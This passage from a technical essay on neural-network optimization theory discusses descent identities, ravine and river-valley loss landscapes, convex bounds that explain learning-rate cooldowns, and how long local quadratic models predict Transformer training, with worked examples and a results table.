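$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta + s\Delta) - f(\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(\theta + s\Delta)^\top\Delta\big] .$$

The identity requires only that integrating the slope along a line gives the change in the loss. It holds even for $|x|$, which has no smoothness constant. Without random scaling, a step of $\Delta = -1$ from $x = 0.5$ leaves $|x|$ unchanged, but the slope at the new point times the step is $+1$. With random scaling, both sides of the identity equal 0.213.

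A proof can then focus on choosing proposals $\Delta$ whose products with the gradients are as negative as possible. Zhang and Cutkosky do this with a standard online learning method, and the result is SGD with momentum, except for the random factor $s$. The analysis still assumes bounded gradients and bounded noise variance. It also redefines convergence to mean that the average gradient over a set of recent points is small and the points are not too spread out, so the gradients at individual points can stay large.

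Tran and colleagues tested the identity on GPT-2, using SGD with momentum and AdamW. With random scaling, the running total of $\nabla f^\top\Delta$ fell and closely followed the change in the loss, but the total for the actual step, $s\Delta$, kept rising. The paper by Zhang and Cutkosky equates the two products at one point, which is wrong in general. On the parabola, when $\eta$ is between $1/(2L)$ and $1/L$, the expected product with $\Delta$ is negative but the expected product with $s\Delta$ is positive, because the factor $s$ gives the most weight to the longest steps, which overshoot the most.

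The match with the loss is reassuring, but we can infer little about the landscape from it because the identity holds for almost any loss. Random scaling also halves the range of usable step sizes on a parabola, where the expected loss falls only for $\eta < 1/L$ instead of $\eta < 2/L$.

### A ravine made by opposing examples

Tran and colleagues suggest that the optimizer bounces between the walls of a narrow ravine while it moves slowly along the floor. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, offer a possible reason for such ravines. They looked for the training examples whose loss changed most in a single step, and found pairs of groups that pull the weights in opposite directions. In images, treating blue sky as evidence of a plane lowers the loss on pictures of planes and raises it on other pictures with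 sky. In text, one pair consisted of passages where a colon is followed by "the" and passages where it is followed by a line break.

Suppose a model has to choose between these two tokens after a colon. They are equally common, and the model gives the line break a probability of $1/(1+e^{-20x})$, where $x$ is a weight and 20 is the size of the feature. The average loss is lowest at $x = 0$, where the curvature is $20^2/4 = 100$. The gradient there is $-10$ on examples with a line break and $+10$ on the others, so it averages to zero. The gradient noise has a standard deviation of 10 for a single example and 1 for a batch of 100.

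Adding a second weight $y$ with a gentle constant slope gives a simple model of the ravine:

$$f(x, y) = 50x^2 - 0.1y .$$

Let the noise along $x$ have standard deviation 1, and use a step size of 0.01. Each gradient step cancels the current $x$, and the noise then moves it by about 0.01 in a random direction. Averaged over many steps:

- The loss falls by 0.0001 per step, all of it from progress along $y$.
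- The update correlation is $+0.0099$.
- The convexity gap is $-0.01$.

A positive update correlation, a negative gap and a falling loss can all occur on a convex quadratic. The gap always equals the change in the loss minus the update correlation, so it must be negative when the loss falls and the correlation is positive. On ImageNet, Tran and colleagues found that the gap and the correlation were both positive on average, which implies that the loss on the next batch rose on average. This is possible in training that repeats its data, since an example's loss can drop when the optimizer uses it and rise again before the optimizer next uses it.

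The example also shows that a positive correlation doesn't rule out the descent lemma. Here $L = 100$, the noise variance is 1 and the step size is $1/L$, so the assumptions of the standard theorem hold exactly. The predicted decrease $a$ is 0.0101 and the penalty $b$ is 0.01005. The lemma still guarantees a decrease of 0.00005 per step, half the actual decrease. But this is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a slight overestimate of $L$ would eliminate the guarantee. Tran and colleagues go too far in treating a negative correlation as something every descent proof predicts, since noise can reverse the sign.

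A positive correlation also doesn't prove that the optimizer bounces. With a step size of 0.001, each gradient step removes only a tenth of $x$ and never overshoots, but random kicks up the walls still produce a slightly positive correlation of about 0.00004. Tran and colleagues trained each model on a single GPU, which suggests small batches and a lot of noise. Rosenfeld and Risteski have better evidence for bouncing, because most of their runs used full batches. The losses of opposing groups of examples alternated with growing amplitude, and at every step the loss rose on about half of all training examples. Their detailed evidence is from image classifiers, though they report the same pattern in Transformers trained on text.

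In the ravine, the gradient at a single point typically has size 1, while the average gradient has size only 0.1. The convergence target of Zhang and Cutkosky helps here because it lets the gradients on opposite walls cancel.

### The river valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, use a similar picture to explain a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. The loss falls slowly during the constant stage and sharply during the final cooldown. They describe the landscape as a river valley, where the river is a curve on which the gradient always points in the flattest direction of the Hessian. The loss then has two parts, one from the position along the river and one from the height above it.

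Noise keeps the weights above the river. When the learning rate $\eta$ is small, this adds about $\eta\sigma^2/4$ to the loss for each steep direction, where $\sigma$ is the noise along that direction, regardless of how steep it is. (The theorem of Wen and colleagues gives twice this value, which doesn't affect the argument.) A higher learning rate therefore keeps the weights higher above the river, though it also moves them along it faster. In the two-variable ravine, the extra loss is 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.01. Cutting the rate to 0.001 removes about 0.0047 of it within about 20 steps. Moving along the river at the higher rate would take 47 steps to reduce the loss by as much. After that, progress along the river is ten times slower than it was before the cut.

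Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The loss dipped midway along the line between two checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate stage, at 20 and 25 billion tokens, as it would between two points on opposite walls of the valley. When they lowered the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the last.

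They trace the steep directions to uncertain tokens. In their model of a small artificial language, the total curvature for one context is $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$ at the minimum, where $p_j$ is the true probability of continuation $j$. The curvature is 0.5 for two equally likely continuations and 0.02 if one of the two has probability 0.99. This fits the colon example, where uncertainty creates both the steepness and the noise.

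The formal definition fits Transformers less well than the informal picture does. It requires a single flat direction, with every other direction positively curved and at least four times as steep. Measured spectra have a long tail of small eigenvalues, and negative ones too. Wen and colleagues propose a river with many dimensions but leave the analysis to future work. Even the existing theorem for noise-free gradient descent covers only very small step sizes. If the steep curvatures range from 1 to 100, the theorem requires $\eta$ below 0.00005, although gradient descent is stable up to 0.02.

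### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

The drop during cooldown also follows from convex theory, without any assumption about valleys or smoothness. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, start from a bound on the loss at the last step of SGD. Let the learning rate at step $t$ be $\eta h_t$, where $\eta$ is the base rate and $h_t$ the schedule. Let $D$ be the distance from the start to $\theta^*$ and $G$ a bound on the root-mean-square gradient norm. With $S_k = \sum_{t=k}^T h_t$ and $Q_k = \sum_{t=k}^T h_t^2$,

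$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta_T) - f(\theta^*)] \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta S_1} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}\left(\frac{Q_1}{S_1} + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{h_k}{S_{k+1}}\frac{Q_k}{S_k}\right).$$

For a constant learning rate, the terms of the last sum are $1/(T-k)$, so the sum grows as $\log T$. A cooldown makes the last terms smaller and removes the logarithm. With the best $\eta$ for each schedule and $T = 50{,}000$, the bound is about $3.5\,DG/\sqrt T$ for a constant rate, $2.2\,DG/\sqrt T$ if the rate falls linearly to zero over the last 20 percent of the run, and $2\,DG/\sqrt T$ if it falls linearly from the start.

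Plotted over a run, this bound has nearly the same shape as the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model trained with AdamW, including the drop during cooldown. It also predicts that the best base learning rate for a cosine schedule is about twice that for a constant rate with a short cooldown, which agrees with earlier experiments. Schaipp and colleagues also found the drop in computed worst cases, so it is not an artifact of a loose upper bound. The drop is clearly visible only if the gradient norm doesn't go to zero, and in large-scale training it typically doesn't.

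They then used the bound to choose learning rates. When they extended runs from 50,000 steps to 100,000 or 200,000, they lowered the learning rate to 52.5 or 37.5 percent of its earlier value, as the theory predicted. This improved the final loss by about 0.01 over keeping the old rate, a gain that would otherwise have taken 6 to 7 percent more training. They also used the theory to predict how much higher the base rate should be if the decay starts at the beginning of the run instead of in the last fifth. The prediction was almost exactly right for a 124-million-parameter model, and the final loss was 2.954, compared with 2.966 for the best run that decayed only in the last fifth.

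These tests compare schedules with one another. The theory doesn't predict the loss because $D$ and $G$ are unknown, and Schaipp and colleagues set both to 1 for their curves. The theory also describes SGD, while they trained their language models with AdamW. They say they cannot explain why a convex theory fits a non-convex problem.

### Predicting training from a checkpoint

Meterez and colleagues tested how long a simple local model can approximate the real loss. At intervals of 10 percent of training, they built two approximations to the loss of their 150-million-parameter Transformer around the current weights. The linearized model replaces the network with its linear approximation but keeps the cross-entropy loss. The quadratic model, which they also used in their stability tests, makes the loss quadratic as well. Both are convex. They trained on each approximation for another 10 percent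 of the token budget, with the same optimizer state and learning-rate schedule as in the real run, and evaluated the resulting weights on the real network.

The table gives the percentage of the total budget over which the predicted decrease in loss since the checkpoint stayed within 10 percent of the actual decrease. The highest possible value is 10.

| Checkpoint | Linearized, batch 1 | Quadratic, batch 1 | Linearized, batch 64 | Quadratic, batch 64 | Linearized, batch 1,024 | Quadratic, batch 1,024 |
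|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
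| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

Early in training, the linearized and quadratic models both fail almost immediately, after about 0.3 percent of the training budget, or about 9 optimizer steps with batches of 1,024 sequences. From the 90 percent checkpoint, both stay accurate for at least 8.4 percent of the budget at every batch size. In the middle of training, the linearized model usually stays accurate for longer than the quadratic one, so part of the error comes from treating cross-entropy as a quadratic.

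The improvement may owe more to the falling learning rate than to the stage of training. These runs used a cosine schedule, and from the 90 percent checkpoint onward the learning rate was 10 to 13 percent of its peak. The learning rates in the last tenth of the run add up to the same total as about 1.1 percent of the run at the peak rate. By that measure, the range of the large-batch predictions grows about fourfold between the 10 and 90 percent checkpoints, instead of more than thirtyfold. When Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and evaluated averaged weights, the approximations were much less stable and followed the real run very poorly, which also points to the learning rate. They suspect edge-of-stability behavior is the cause. A quadratic lacks the self-stabilization that keeps a real run from diverging at the edge of stability.

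### Why simple theories can work where the proofs fail

A positive update correlation need not contradict convex theory or local quadratic models. The ravine has a positive update correlation, and both apply to it because it is convex and quadratic. A descent proof reduces the whole landscape to a single constant $L$ and assumes the worst possible curvature at every step. A quadratic model instead keeps the curvature of each direction, so it can predict that motion across the ravine averages out while motion along it adds up.

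The local models also cover less than the proofs do. They need a new expansion at each checkpoint and don't predict how the curvature will change before the next one. Accurate quadratics at ten consecutive checkpoints would not establish a smoothness constant for the whole run or show that the run ends near the lowest possible loss.

The negative convexity ratio of GPT-2 is harder to reconcile with the convex theory of schedules. That theory requires the convexity inequality to hold for an endpoint $\theta^*$, which can be any point, such as a nearby local minimum. Tran and colleagues measured the ratio against the end of another run, which may lie in a distant but equivalent part of the landscape. Measuring it against later checkpoints of the same run would be a fairer test. A positive ratio there would make the success of the convex bounds much less surprising, but if the ratio were still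 negative, their success would need a different explanation.
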